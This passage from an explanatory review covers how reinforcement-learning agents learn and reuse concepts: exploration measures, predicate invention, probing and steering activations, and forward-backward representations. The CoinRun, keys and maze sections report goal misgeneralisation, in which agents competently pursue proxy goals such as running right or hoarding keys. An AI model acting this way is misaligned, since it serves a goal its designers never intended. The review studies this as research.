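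This is a better sign of reuse than the drawings, because the agents had not set these goals themselves. But the comparison doesn't show that choosing their own goals caused the difference, since the other agents had no experience of the island at all. A comparison with agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned tasks would be more informative. The goals the agents chose also came partly from people, because Claude had learned about basketball and constellations from text, and Syzov notes that the setup pushed the agents toward humanlike behaviour.

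### How people explore

Voyager and Eko relied on a language model's sense of what was worth trying. Another approach rewards an agent for some general property of its experience, such as variety. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, published in PNAS in November, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared children aged 8 to 12, adults and artificial agents on three such measures. All of them played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. A preprint with the same title, by Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), defines the measures:

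- Entropy measures the variety of situations a player has been in. If $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, entropy is $-\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)$. Equal time in four states gives 2 bits, and staying in one state gives 0.
- Information gain measures how new the player's experiences are. Trying an action in a state for the $N$th time adds $\log(1+N)-\log N$, which is 0.69 the first time and about 0.10 the tenth.
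- Empowerment measures control, or how much the choice of action $A$ determines the next state $S'$. In state $s$ it is $\max_{p(a)} I(S';A\mid s)$, where $I$ is mutual information. Four actions with four different, reliable results give 2 bits, and actions that do nothing give 0.

(The Little Alchemy study used "empowerment" in a different sense.)

People played for up to 20 minutes with no stated aim and no visible score. In the PNAS version, entropy, information gain and empowerment all increased with progress in the game for both adults and children, although in children the link was weaker for information gain than for the other two. The preprint found no significant link for information gain and suggested that players can score highly on this measure by trying many actions that have no effect. Across people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept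 rising. Lidayan and colleagues take this to mean that variety matters more early in exploration and control more later.

In the preprint, adults beat the agents trained to seek entropy or information gain on every exploration score, although those agents had a million steps of practice. An agent trained on a reward tailored to the game averaged about as many achievements per episode as adults. Children talked to themselves about twice as much as adults, and those whose self-talk was more often about goals, such as "I need meat!", tended to explore better. This is only preliminary evidence that stating a goal helps, because children who play well may have more goals to talk about.

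The links between progress and the three measures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The researchers' description of each state includes what the player is carrying, so any player who makes a pickaxe enters new states almost by definition. The researchers also did not train the preprint's agents on empowerment, so they did not test its value as a reward late in exploration.

People and language models also differ in how well they choose experiments. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026), both had to find out which objects activate a detector. Adults were much better at identifying rules that require two objects together when they could choose their own tests, though these rules still took them more tests than rules where one object is enough. Some leading language models came close to people's accuracy but often explored less efficiently.

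Entropy, information gain and empowerment all count states, so they depend on which distinctions the states include. For example, Lidayan and colleagues left small differences in the positions of trees out of their states, so an agent that sought variety in those states would have no reason to learn about these differences. Exploration rewards can get an agent to use its concepts more widely, but the agent can't necessarily learn from them which concept it lacks.

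### Inventing a predicate after a failure

*Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSYNC, a method that gives a robot both a new skill and a new predicate when a plan fails. The robot starts with some skills, such as reaching and grasping, and some predicates, such as "holding the hammer". Its planner represents each skill by the predicates that must be true beforehand and the ones the skill changes.

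In one simulated task, the robot has to get a hammer out of a drawer. Its planner has no predicate for whether the drawer is open, so it tries to reach for the hammer and fails. ReSYNC then proceeds as follows:

1. It creates more failures of the same kind by varying the position of the drawer relative to the hammer.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a recovery skill. The robot succeeds if it reaches a state from which its old planner can finish the task. Nobody tells it to open the drawer, but it learns to pull.
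3. It generates examples of pulling the drawer in other situations, including when the drawer is empty. Without these, the robot could confuse "the drawer is open" with "the hammer is in an open drawer".
4. It proposes predicates by guessing how each skill would affect them, and trains a small network to recognise each one. It discards those whose networks can't fit the data.
5. From the rest, it adds the predicate that most improves planning, then repeats this until no other predicate helps. Finally, it works out which skills need or change the new predicates.

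The fourth step needs no human labels. Suppose ReSYNC starts from the hypothesis that pulling makes a predicate true and grasping doesn't change it. Let $t$ be 1 if a skill makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false and 0 if it changes nothing. When $t$ is 1 or −1, the network's output should be $(1-t)/2$ before the skill and $(1+t)/2$ afterwards. So pulling should take the output from 0 to 1, and grasping should leave it the same, whatever it was. The network has to learn a property of the objects that behaves this way. How far the drawer is open is a good candidate, and a person could call the resulting predicate "is open".

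The robot can now use pulling for another goal. In a held-out task, it had to put the hammer into a closed drawer, and its planner added a pull to open the drawer before the robot reached inside. This table shows success on held-out tasks after the first stage of training. The methods in the second and third columns had also learned recovery skills, but one used them only after detecting a failure, and the other learned predicates without the extra examples from step 3. GPT-5.4 planned from an image, a worked example and an incomplete description of the skills.

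| Domain | ReSYNC | Recovery only after failure | Predicates without extra examples | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport across ice | 76% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Stacking blocks | 76% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Hammer and drawer | 96% | 1% | 59% | 29% |
| Rearranging objects | 57% | 0% | 48% | 26% |

Recovery after failure succeeded 68% of the time on the hammer task used for training, but only 1% of the time on the held-out version. The robot had a skill for opening drawers, but it was of little use when the robot didn't know to open the drawer first. ReSYNC also worked on a physical arm, which learned in training to move a block out of the corner of a box so that it could pick the block up. In the test, the arm used this skill to prevent a failure when inserting the block into a tower.

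The invented predicate meets all three tests for a concept. Researchers can read its value from the classifier, the planner's choice of action depends on it, and it serves more than one goal. However, when the robot learned a second recovery skill for stacking blocks, its older predicates became unreliable in the new situations. Its success rate on new tasks was 84% when ReSYNC adjusted the old classifiers and 47% when it didn't.

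People still designed the sequence of failures and gave the robot its first skills and predicates, and the method needs a simulator that it can reset. ReSYNC's observations already included the position of every object and how far the drawer was open, so it formed the concept "is open" from information it had but had not used. It could not have invented a predicate for heat, because its observations did not include temperature.

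### Learning what "left of" means

In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) start with the terms and have the agent learn what they refer to. A language model writes rules for an Atari game, such as "go right if you are left of a ladder", and a rough general definition of "left of". A small network then adjusts this definition to earn more reward, while a second training signal discourages large changes to it.

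The adjustments differ between games. In *Kangaroo*, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, "left of a ladder" came to mean to the left of the ladder and on the same platform. In *Skiing*, "left of a flag" came to mean left of it and slightly uphill, so the player could steer before reaching the flag. In a version of *Kangaroo* without enemies, the agent scored 3,625 with these learned meanings, compared with 3,683 for definitions written by experts and 910 for the language model's unadjusted definitions.

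Results in the full games were mixed. In *Kangaroo*, GRAIL had the highest score but reached the top of the screen only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the version with the experts' definitions. In *Seaquest*, where the player rescues divers, only GRAIL completed a rescue mission, but the version with the experts' definitions scored more points.

Some terms also acquired the wrong meaning. In some runs, GRAIL applied "on a ladder" mostly near the top platform, even when the ladder was lower down. Shindo and colleagues suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused this. Such a distorted meaning can work well for one goal but mislead the agent when it has a reason to stay on the ground. GRAIL also learned its terms separately for each game and could not add a term that the language model had left out.

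### From useful features to new skills

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, has proposed a cycle in which an agent would build its own concepts without a language model or a starting list of predicates. The agent constructs features, which are numbers computed from its experience, and identifies the useful ones. It turns each useful feature into a subtask, learns a skill that solves the subtask, and learns a model of what the skill does so that it can plan with it. The agent keeps the features that help with planning and builds new ones from them.

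For a feature $x_i$, the subtask is roughly to act for $k$ steps and stop where this total is as high as possible:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}r_k + \gamma^k\big(V(s_k) + b\,x_i(s_k)\big).$$

The first terms are the ordinary rewards along the way, $V(s_k)$ is the value of the state where the agent stops, and $b$ sets the size of the bonus for the feature. If the fetching robot had a feature for an open cupboard, it would learn to open the cupboard without driving through a stack of plates. With a model of this skill, it could predict in one planning step that opening the cupboard makes the mugs reachable, without simulating every movement of its arm.

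Sutton, Machado and colleagues tested the later steps in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In small grid worlds, agents learned skills from subtasks of this kind, learned models of those skills and used the models to plan more efficiently. But the researchers supplied the features. When Sutton presented the full design, called OaK, in 2025, he said the unsolved problems included creating good new features and getting deep networks to keep learning reliably.

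ReSYNC has done something similar in the opposite order. It learns a skill first and then the predicate that determines when the robot uses it. It can do this partly because a failed plan narrows the search to one skill and the few objects involved. An agent following Sutton's proposal would have to search everything it observes for useful features.

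## When the goal or the setting is new, which concept steers the agent?

GRAIL was meant to learn "on a ladder" but sometimes learned something closer to "near the top platform". Its designers could spot the error because each term had its own small network. Most policy networks have no such labelled parts. Two agents with the same training score may rely on different concepts, and their behaviour may not differ until the goal or the setting changes. Researchers can sometimes find the difference earlier by looking inside the networks.

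### Reading activations and changing them

A network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, between receiving an observation and producing an action. The simplest probes for reading them are linear. To build one, researchers record many sets of activations $g$, label each with the correct answer, and fit a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. The probe's output is the answer with the highest score, $w_k^\top g$.

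A probe can accurately predict whether a concept is present even if the agent doesn't use that concept. Suppose every red mug in the fetching robot's training had a handle, and no other mug did. A probe for handles could then succeed by detecting only colour. The network might also encode handles when it processes edges, but not use that information to select an action.

Researchers can test whether the agent uses the information a probe finds by intervening on the activations while the agent acts. One way is to add the probe's weights for answer $k$, replacing $g$ with $g + w_k$, which makes the activations look more like they do when the answer is $k$. If the agent then acts as if the answer were $k$, its actions depend on that information. Any large change can disrupt a network, so researchers also try random changes of similar size. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because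 the network may also hold the same information elsewhere.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no separate world model and wasn't trained to plan. Its network runs through its three layers three times before each move and keeps 32 numbers per layer for each square of the grid.

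The researchers guessed that a network that plans would represent two things about every square:

- whether the player will step onto it again, and from which direction
- whether a box will leave it again, and in which direction

A probe given only one square's 32 numbers in the second layer predicted each box direction with an F1 score between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. A probe given the actual contents of the square and its eight neighbours scored only 0.40 to 0.42. The results did not support another guess, that the network stores a list of its next ten moves, because probes for those moves did only slightly better than probes given the board. The plan seems to be more like a map of directions across the board than a list of moves.

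To test whether the agent follows this map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on that route, and a direction vector to the start of the long one. In half of the levels the routes were for the player, and in the other half they were for a box. This table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route:

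| Layer changed | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors also worked sometimes, with widely varying results, but the probe's vectors did much better in every layer. After these interventions, the probes also showed a new plan that followed the long route.

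Interventions could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and the agent has to reach a second box at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent failed every level when it could move immediately, but solved most of them when it had to wait a few steps first, which gave it more time to compute. Adding the vector for "the player will step into the corridor" let it solve many of the levels without waiting. It moved the first box out of the way, although the intervention didn't directly change its plan for that box.

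The same map helps explain how the agent copes with unfamiliar levels. It trained on levels with four boxes but also formed plans for five or six. It even planned routes from boxes to targets in levels with no player, though it sometimes lost the plan after a while. When a new wall blocked a planned route, it found another. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it switched in three of the five examples and kept to the longer route in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may stop searching once it has a complete route. They chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often the agent succeeds.

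In all these levels the agent's goal was still to put boxes on targets. Bush and colleagues could therefore read the arrows and show that they affect the agent's actions, but could not show that they would be useful for a second goal. The chess concepts that researchers found in AlphaZero also come from an agent with a single goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game where the player runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles,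 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the coin over going right.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that always moved right and sometimes jumped. The agent was therefore probably picking up coins that happened to be on its way. Armstrong and colleagues think its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

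Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. For a path $\tau$, they compare

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if an agent is pursuing one of many possible rewards $R$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if a simple device $d$ is reacting to what is in front of it. The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each reward or device. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid, paths that led to the goal's old position had an average $-\log p$ of 14.1 under $p_{\text{agt}}$ and 30 under $p_{\text{dev}}$, where lower means more probable. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72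 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The CoinRun agent's value function had apparently learned to value the wall at the end of a level, while its policy had learned to move right. On 950 images from the game, the value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent still went through it in all 114 cases.

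When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at collecting it in the test. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

The difference in reward that produced this change must have been small. Armstrong and colleagues' simple program, which always runs right, missed 44.5% of randomly placed coins. An agent that missed the same share would lose only about 0.9% of its reward if 2% of levels had randomly placed coins.

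Sometimes more variation is needed. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always placed within a region in the top-right corner of a maze. Agents trained with a larger region relied less on location, but they still used it as a guide until the region was quite large.

In other experiments, agents had to choose between two features that had always gone together in training. One agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory. It was treating the keys, which had been a means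 of earning rewards, as the goal.

### A maze network with two goals

An agent that ignores the cheese may not represent where the cheese is, or it may represent the location and head for the corner anyway. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the maze agents, which had been trained with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 area of the maze.

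They first tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Its choice could be predicted 82.4% of the time from three distances, which were the distance from the cheese to the corner, the path length from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. For a given path length, the agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer to the split in a straight line.

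About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, called channels, that roughly correspond to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced their values with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely action at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly through the position of the cheese, but other information in them seems to matter a little.

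The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768, after which it often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding place in the maze. But this control was only partial. In small mazes, the agent's average probability of taking each correct step toward the chosen square was about 0.65 with one channel changed and 0.70 with all 11. At 0.65 per step, it would finish a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

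In another intervention, Mini and colleagues recorded the agent's activations in a maze with and without cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Using both vectors at once produced both effects.

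So this agent had not discarded the concept its reward depended on. It represented the cheese and often acted on it, but in some mazes the corner had more influence. The CoinRun agent may be different, since its value function hardly responded to the coin. Langosco and colleagues did not probe the policy for the coin's position, so we can't tell whether it had discarded that information or just didn't use it. That difference would determine how much new training the agent would need for a later goal that depends on coins.

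### What an earlier goal leaves behind

Agents often train on one goal after another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how this training history affects what an agent does in unfamiliar situations. They trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, making 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, and 96 on one goal and then another.

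They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. With one new colour and two new shapes, there were 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, and each agent played every pair 100 times. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had determined what they should do here. When Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores predicted the agent's preference in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

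Features of an early goal continued to influence agents after they were trained on a new one. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded them. Early goals could also interfere with learning later ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross learned to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

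Brown and Young explain this with a simple model that has one number for each of the ten colours and shapes. An object is described by a list $\phi$, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where $w$ holds the ten numbers and the matrix $S$ describes how easily the network learns each feature and how often it confuses one with another. Training on a goal raises its value to about $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant fitted to the data:

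$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^\top\phi\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi.$$

Suppose that $1/\tau = 2$, every number starts at 0, and the network learns all features equally easily without confusing them. Each stage then calculates how far the goal's value is below 2 and divides that amount equally between the goal's colour and its shape.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
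| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, the red cross starts the second stage with a value of 1 because the agent already values red. It needs only 1 more, so red and cross each gain 0.5. This agent ends up valuing the red diamond at 2.5 and the red cross at 2. The model predicts that if the agent sees both, it will go to the diamond 59% of the time and the cross 36%, although its latest training rewarded only the cross. The last two rows also show why the order matters when two goals share a feature. Brown and Young found this effect in the real agents too.

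Real networks learn some features more easily than others. In the fitted model, crosses had a strength of 8.9, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5, and black (the colour of the maze walls) 1.6. These strengths fit the behaviour of agents trained on a single goal. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

The model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3%, so earlier training matters too. A version given both goals but not their order reached 87.1%, so order matters much less overall. These figures cover 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with different goals or with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Brown and Young fit the model to these same data, but its errors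 were only slightly larger for training histories not used to fit it. When they left out the episodes where the agent reached neither object, accuracy fell to 79.0%.

The study used one type of network, one learning algorithm and simple mazes, and trained each agent only once, so its results may not hold elsewhere. For example, shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Both studies used networks designed for images, so we can't assume that such networks always favour shape.

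The evidence for reuse is more encouraging in the training records, where performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. For some pairs of goals it did not drop at all, because the agent already pursued a feature of the second goal. An agent's tendency to keep pursuing a feature can lead it to the wrong object, but can also give it a head start on a new goal.

### Would training on many goals prevent this?

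Unlike these agents, a goal-conditioned agent receives a description of its goal, which should make some mistakes less likely. Suppose people ask the fetching robot for red mugs, blue mugs, red balls and blue balls, all in random positions on a shelf. If it always drives to the left end, it will usually bring the wrong thing. If it attends only to colour, it will often bring a ball when someone wants a mug. To do well on all four requests, it has to use both colour and shape.

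But training on more goals is not enough. If people ask only for red mugs and blue balls, and the shelf holds nothing else, the robot can succeed at both requests by using colour alone or shape alone. When someone later asks for a blue mug, it may bring a blue ball or a red mug. Adding blue mugs and red balls would help, but adding green boxes and yellow bowls wouldn't, because each colour would still appear with only one shape.

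The XLand agents support this argument, since their training goals mixed colours, shapes and relations and they did well on new combinations. Rohin Shah's rule of thumb that a network generalises along the dimensions that varied in its training also fits CoinRun. The variation need not cover the whole range, since in the coin experiments, training with coins in the last fifth of a level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

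Training on varied goals also can't teach an agent to distinguish two things that always occur together if the same behavior earns the reward for both. Suppose a CoinRun agent is trained to "reach the coin" and to "reach the wall", but the coin is always beside the wall. Running right earns the reward for both goals. To teach the difference, training has to include either levels with the coin elsewhere or a goal that requires the agent to distinguish the two, such as touching the wall without taking the coin.

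Describing the goal can even create a new problem. If people ask for mugs only in the kitchen and for balls only in the nursery during training, the robot can learn to ignore the request and choose the object based on the room. It would seem to follow instructions until someone asked for a ball in the kitchen. Training it on each request in both rooms would prevent this, but the designers would have to notice that requests and rooms were correlated.

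The effects of training order are harder to predict for these agents. Brown and Young's agents had no way to tell which of their two goals applied, so an old preference could easily interfere with a new one. A goal description might let a network keep the two preferences separate. Many goal-conditioned agents practise all their goals together, but OMNI-EPIC starts each new agent from a network trained on an earlier task, so the new agent may keep some of the old preferences.

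Changing an agent's activations could directly test which concept steers it, but the studies here did this only with agents that had no goal input, and the XLand researchers only read activations. A better experiment would train one agent both to fetch red objects and to avoid them. Researchers would find the activations for "red" while the agent was fetching, then add them at the position of a blue object while it was avoiding red ones. If the agent steered around the blue object, it would be using the same concept for both goals. Before relying on the agent in a new kind of room, they could repeat the test there.

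## Can one set of learned concepts serve every possible goal?

Designers can train a robot both to fetch red objects and to avoid them, but people will also ask for things nobody foresaw. Some researchers therefore try to prepare an agent in advance for any reward function. The theorems behind their methods show fairly precisely what a fixed set of learned features can and can't do.

### Counting future events

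Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, separate what will happen from how much it is worth. Suppose the fetching robot's designers choose two features, time spent in the kitchen and collisions with furniture. For each way of behaving, the robot learns the expected discounted total of each feature, and these totals form a list $\psi$. A reward is then defined by a list of weights $w$, one per feature, and the value of behaving that way is $\psi \cdot w$.

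Suppose the hallway route has $\psi = (6, 0)$ and a shortcut through the living room has $\psi = (8, 1)$. If each moment in the kitchen adds 1 to the return and each collision subtracts 1, the shortcut is better, with a return of 7 against 6. If the owner then buys a glass table and each collision subtracts 5, the hallway is better, with 6 against 3. The robot can work this out without trying either route again, because only the weights have changed. A universal value function could do the same only if it happened to generalise to the new goal.

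The method covers only rewards that are weighted sums of its features, which *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes as the method's central limitation. For example, if the features don't include noise, no choice of weights will make the robot quiet.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, had the agent learn its features from experience instead. They started from the fact that a policy's value depends only on where the policy goes and what the reward is there. Let $M(s,a,s')$ be the discounted number of future visits to state $s'$ that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value of the action is then

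$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

A full table of visits would be far too large, so two networks approximate it. The forward network $F$ takes the current state, an action and a vector $z$, which selects one policy $\pi_z$ from a large family. The backward network $B$ takes a possible future state. Training adjusts them so that

$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s') \approx M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s'),$$

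where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in state $s'$. This step needs no rewards. It compares predictions from one moment to the next, as temporal-difference learning does. Putting the approximation into the first formula gives

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[r(s')B(s')].$$

When given a new reward function, the agent averages $r(s)B(s)$ over states from its stored experience. The result, $z = \mathbb{E}[r(s)B(s)]$, represents the whole reward function. The agent then takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, with no planning or further training.

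Touati and Ollivier proved that if the product of $F$ and $B$ predicts visits exactly, this policy is optimal for every bounded reward. In that case, $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ is the true value of following $\pi_z$, and $\pi_z$ always takes the action with the highest value. A standard result in reinforcement learning is that a policy is optimal if it always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function.

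Goals are easy to combine in this format. Setting $z = B(g)$ sends the agent to a place $g$, and subtracting a multiple of other places' vectors tells it to avoid them. In mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier's agents reached targets while avoiding places that the researchers had forbidden only after training. An agent trained only to reach single places cannot accept a goal that also includes places to avoid.

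### How many numbers a goal needs

Touati and Ollivier showed that an exact solution for every reward exists if $z$ has at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that fewer numbers are not enough. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions needs 400 numbers, and a world with continuous positions would need infinitely many. If $z$ has too few numbers, the predicted values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

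A narrower set of goals can need far fewer numbers. In an example from Touati and Ollivier, an agent on a ring of places can step either way or stay put. $B$ can represent each place as a direction on a circle, and $F$ can give the direction of the place an action leads to. Their product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is highest for the action that brings the agent closest to the goal. Two numbers are therefore enough to reach any single place, however large the ring.

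But suppose the ring is a clock face and the agent's owner will accept either 12 or 6. The vectors for these places point in opposite directions and add up to $(0, 0)$. Every action then scores 0, so the agent has no reason to move.

### A goal that the features can't express

The same thing can happen with ordinary concepts such as colour and side. Suppose the robot stands at the left or right end of a shelf, holding a red or a blue mug. These four states are equally common in its experience. Let colour be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let side be +1 for left and −1 for right. Let $B = (\text{colour}, \text{side})$.

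| What earns reward | Red, left | Red, right | Blue, left | Blue, right | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | (1, 0) |
| Colour × side | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Red on the left only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (¼, ¼) |

The goal in the second row is to sort the mugs, with red on the left and blue on the right. The first entry of its $z$ is the average of colour × side × colour. This equals the average of side, which is 0. The second entry is 0 for the same reason. The agent therefore responds as if there were no reward. If its designers add colour × side as a third feature, the goal becomes $(0, 0, 1)$ and is as easy to state as colour.

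Sorting depends on a distinction this agent has never used. The agent can only add its features, not multiply them, so its goals have never required it to tell sorted mugs from unsorted ones. To a person, sorting looks like a new combination because it involves only colour and side. The two features still identify all four states, so a later network that read them could compute the product.

If $B$ held only colour, it would give the same output for a red mug on the left and a red mug on the right. No later computation on $B$ could then recover which side the mug was on.

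The agent can also pursue a distorted version of a goal. Touati and Ollivier proved that, if $B$ is fixed, training of $F$ succeeds fully and the data cover every state, the agent acts optimally for $r_B$, the weighted sum of the features that comes closest to the true reward. For "red on the left only", $r_B$ is ½ when both properties match, 0 when one does and −½ when neither does. An agent might have to choose between a state where exactly one property matches and a gamble with a 40% chance of both matching and a 60% chance of neither. Under the true reward, the gamble is better, with an expected reward of 0.4 rather than 0. Under $r_B$, the gamble is worth −0.1 and the certain option 0, so the agent turns the gamble down.

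Touati and Ollivier also limit how much this can cost:

$$\text{lost value} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s |r(s) - r_B(s)|.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent can collect a total discounted reward of at most 100, and a mismatch of 0.01 reduces its total by at most 2. For the sorting goal, $r_B$ is 0 everywhere and the mismatch is 1, so the formula gives no useful limit on how much reward the agent could lose.

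Adding every possible product soon becomes impractical. Two yes-or-no properties give four states, which need three features, apart from a constant, to express every reward. Ten properties need 1,023 features, and 20 need over a million. Most of these features would serve goals that nobody has, such as a reward that depends on whether an even number of seven unrelated properties hold. In practice, the learned features need to cover only the rewards people care about.

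### A humanoid that accepts new rewards

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested this on a simulated human body. Their model, Meta Motivo, learned a forward-backward representation while a second training signal kept its movements close to those in about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. They then gave it 45 rewards, 50 poses to reach and a set of movements to copy, none of which it had trained on explicitly.

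The table compares the model with specialist agents, most of which trained from scratch on a single task. Each figure is the model's average score as a share of the best specialist's.

| Test | Standard model (25 million parameters) | Larger model (288 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting reward | 61% | 72% |
| Staying close to a pose | 69% | 84% |
| Reaching a pose | 48% | 67% |
| Copying new movements | 88% | 89% |

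The 61% probably understates how well the model did what people wanted. Human judges found that Meta Motivo and the specialists carried out the reward tasks about equally often, and rated its movements more human-like in 83% of cases. The rewards didn't specify much about how to move, and the model learned much of that from the recordings.

The model also struggled with movements unlike those in the recordings, such as movements on the ground. It received only the position and motion of its own body, so no choice of $z$ could make it fetch a mug it could not observe. *BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on the same algorithm for humanoid control and reports that nearby values of $z$ produce related behaviour, which makes it easier to adjust a movement with a little extra training.

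### Is the limit in the features or in the training?

Forward-backward training tends to keep features that describe large-scale, slowly changing aspects of the world. In one of Touati and Ollivier's mazes, an agent with 25 features often stopped right next to its goal because the features did not clearly distinguish neighbouring squares.

*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2024) lets the later features depend on the first part of $z$. For example, once the agent has found that the reward is in the top left of a maze, it can use features that distinguish places there. In the mug example, a third feature could compute colour × side whenever the first two entries of $z$ were 0. In theory, this removes the restriction to weighted sums. The change improved goal-reaching by 15% on a simulated arm and made a moderate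 difference elsewhere. Cetin and colleagues concluded that the range of goals the model could express was not the main limit in the environments they tested.

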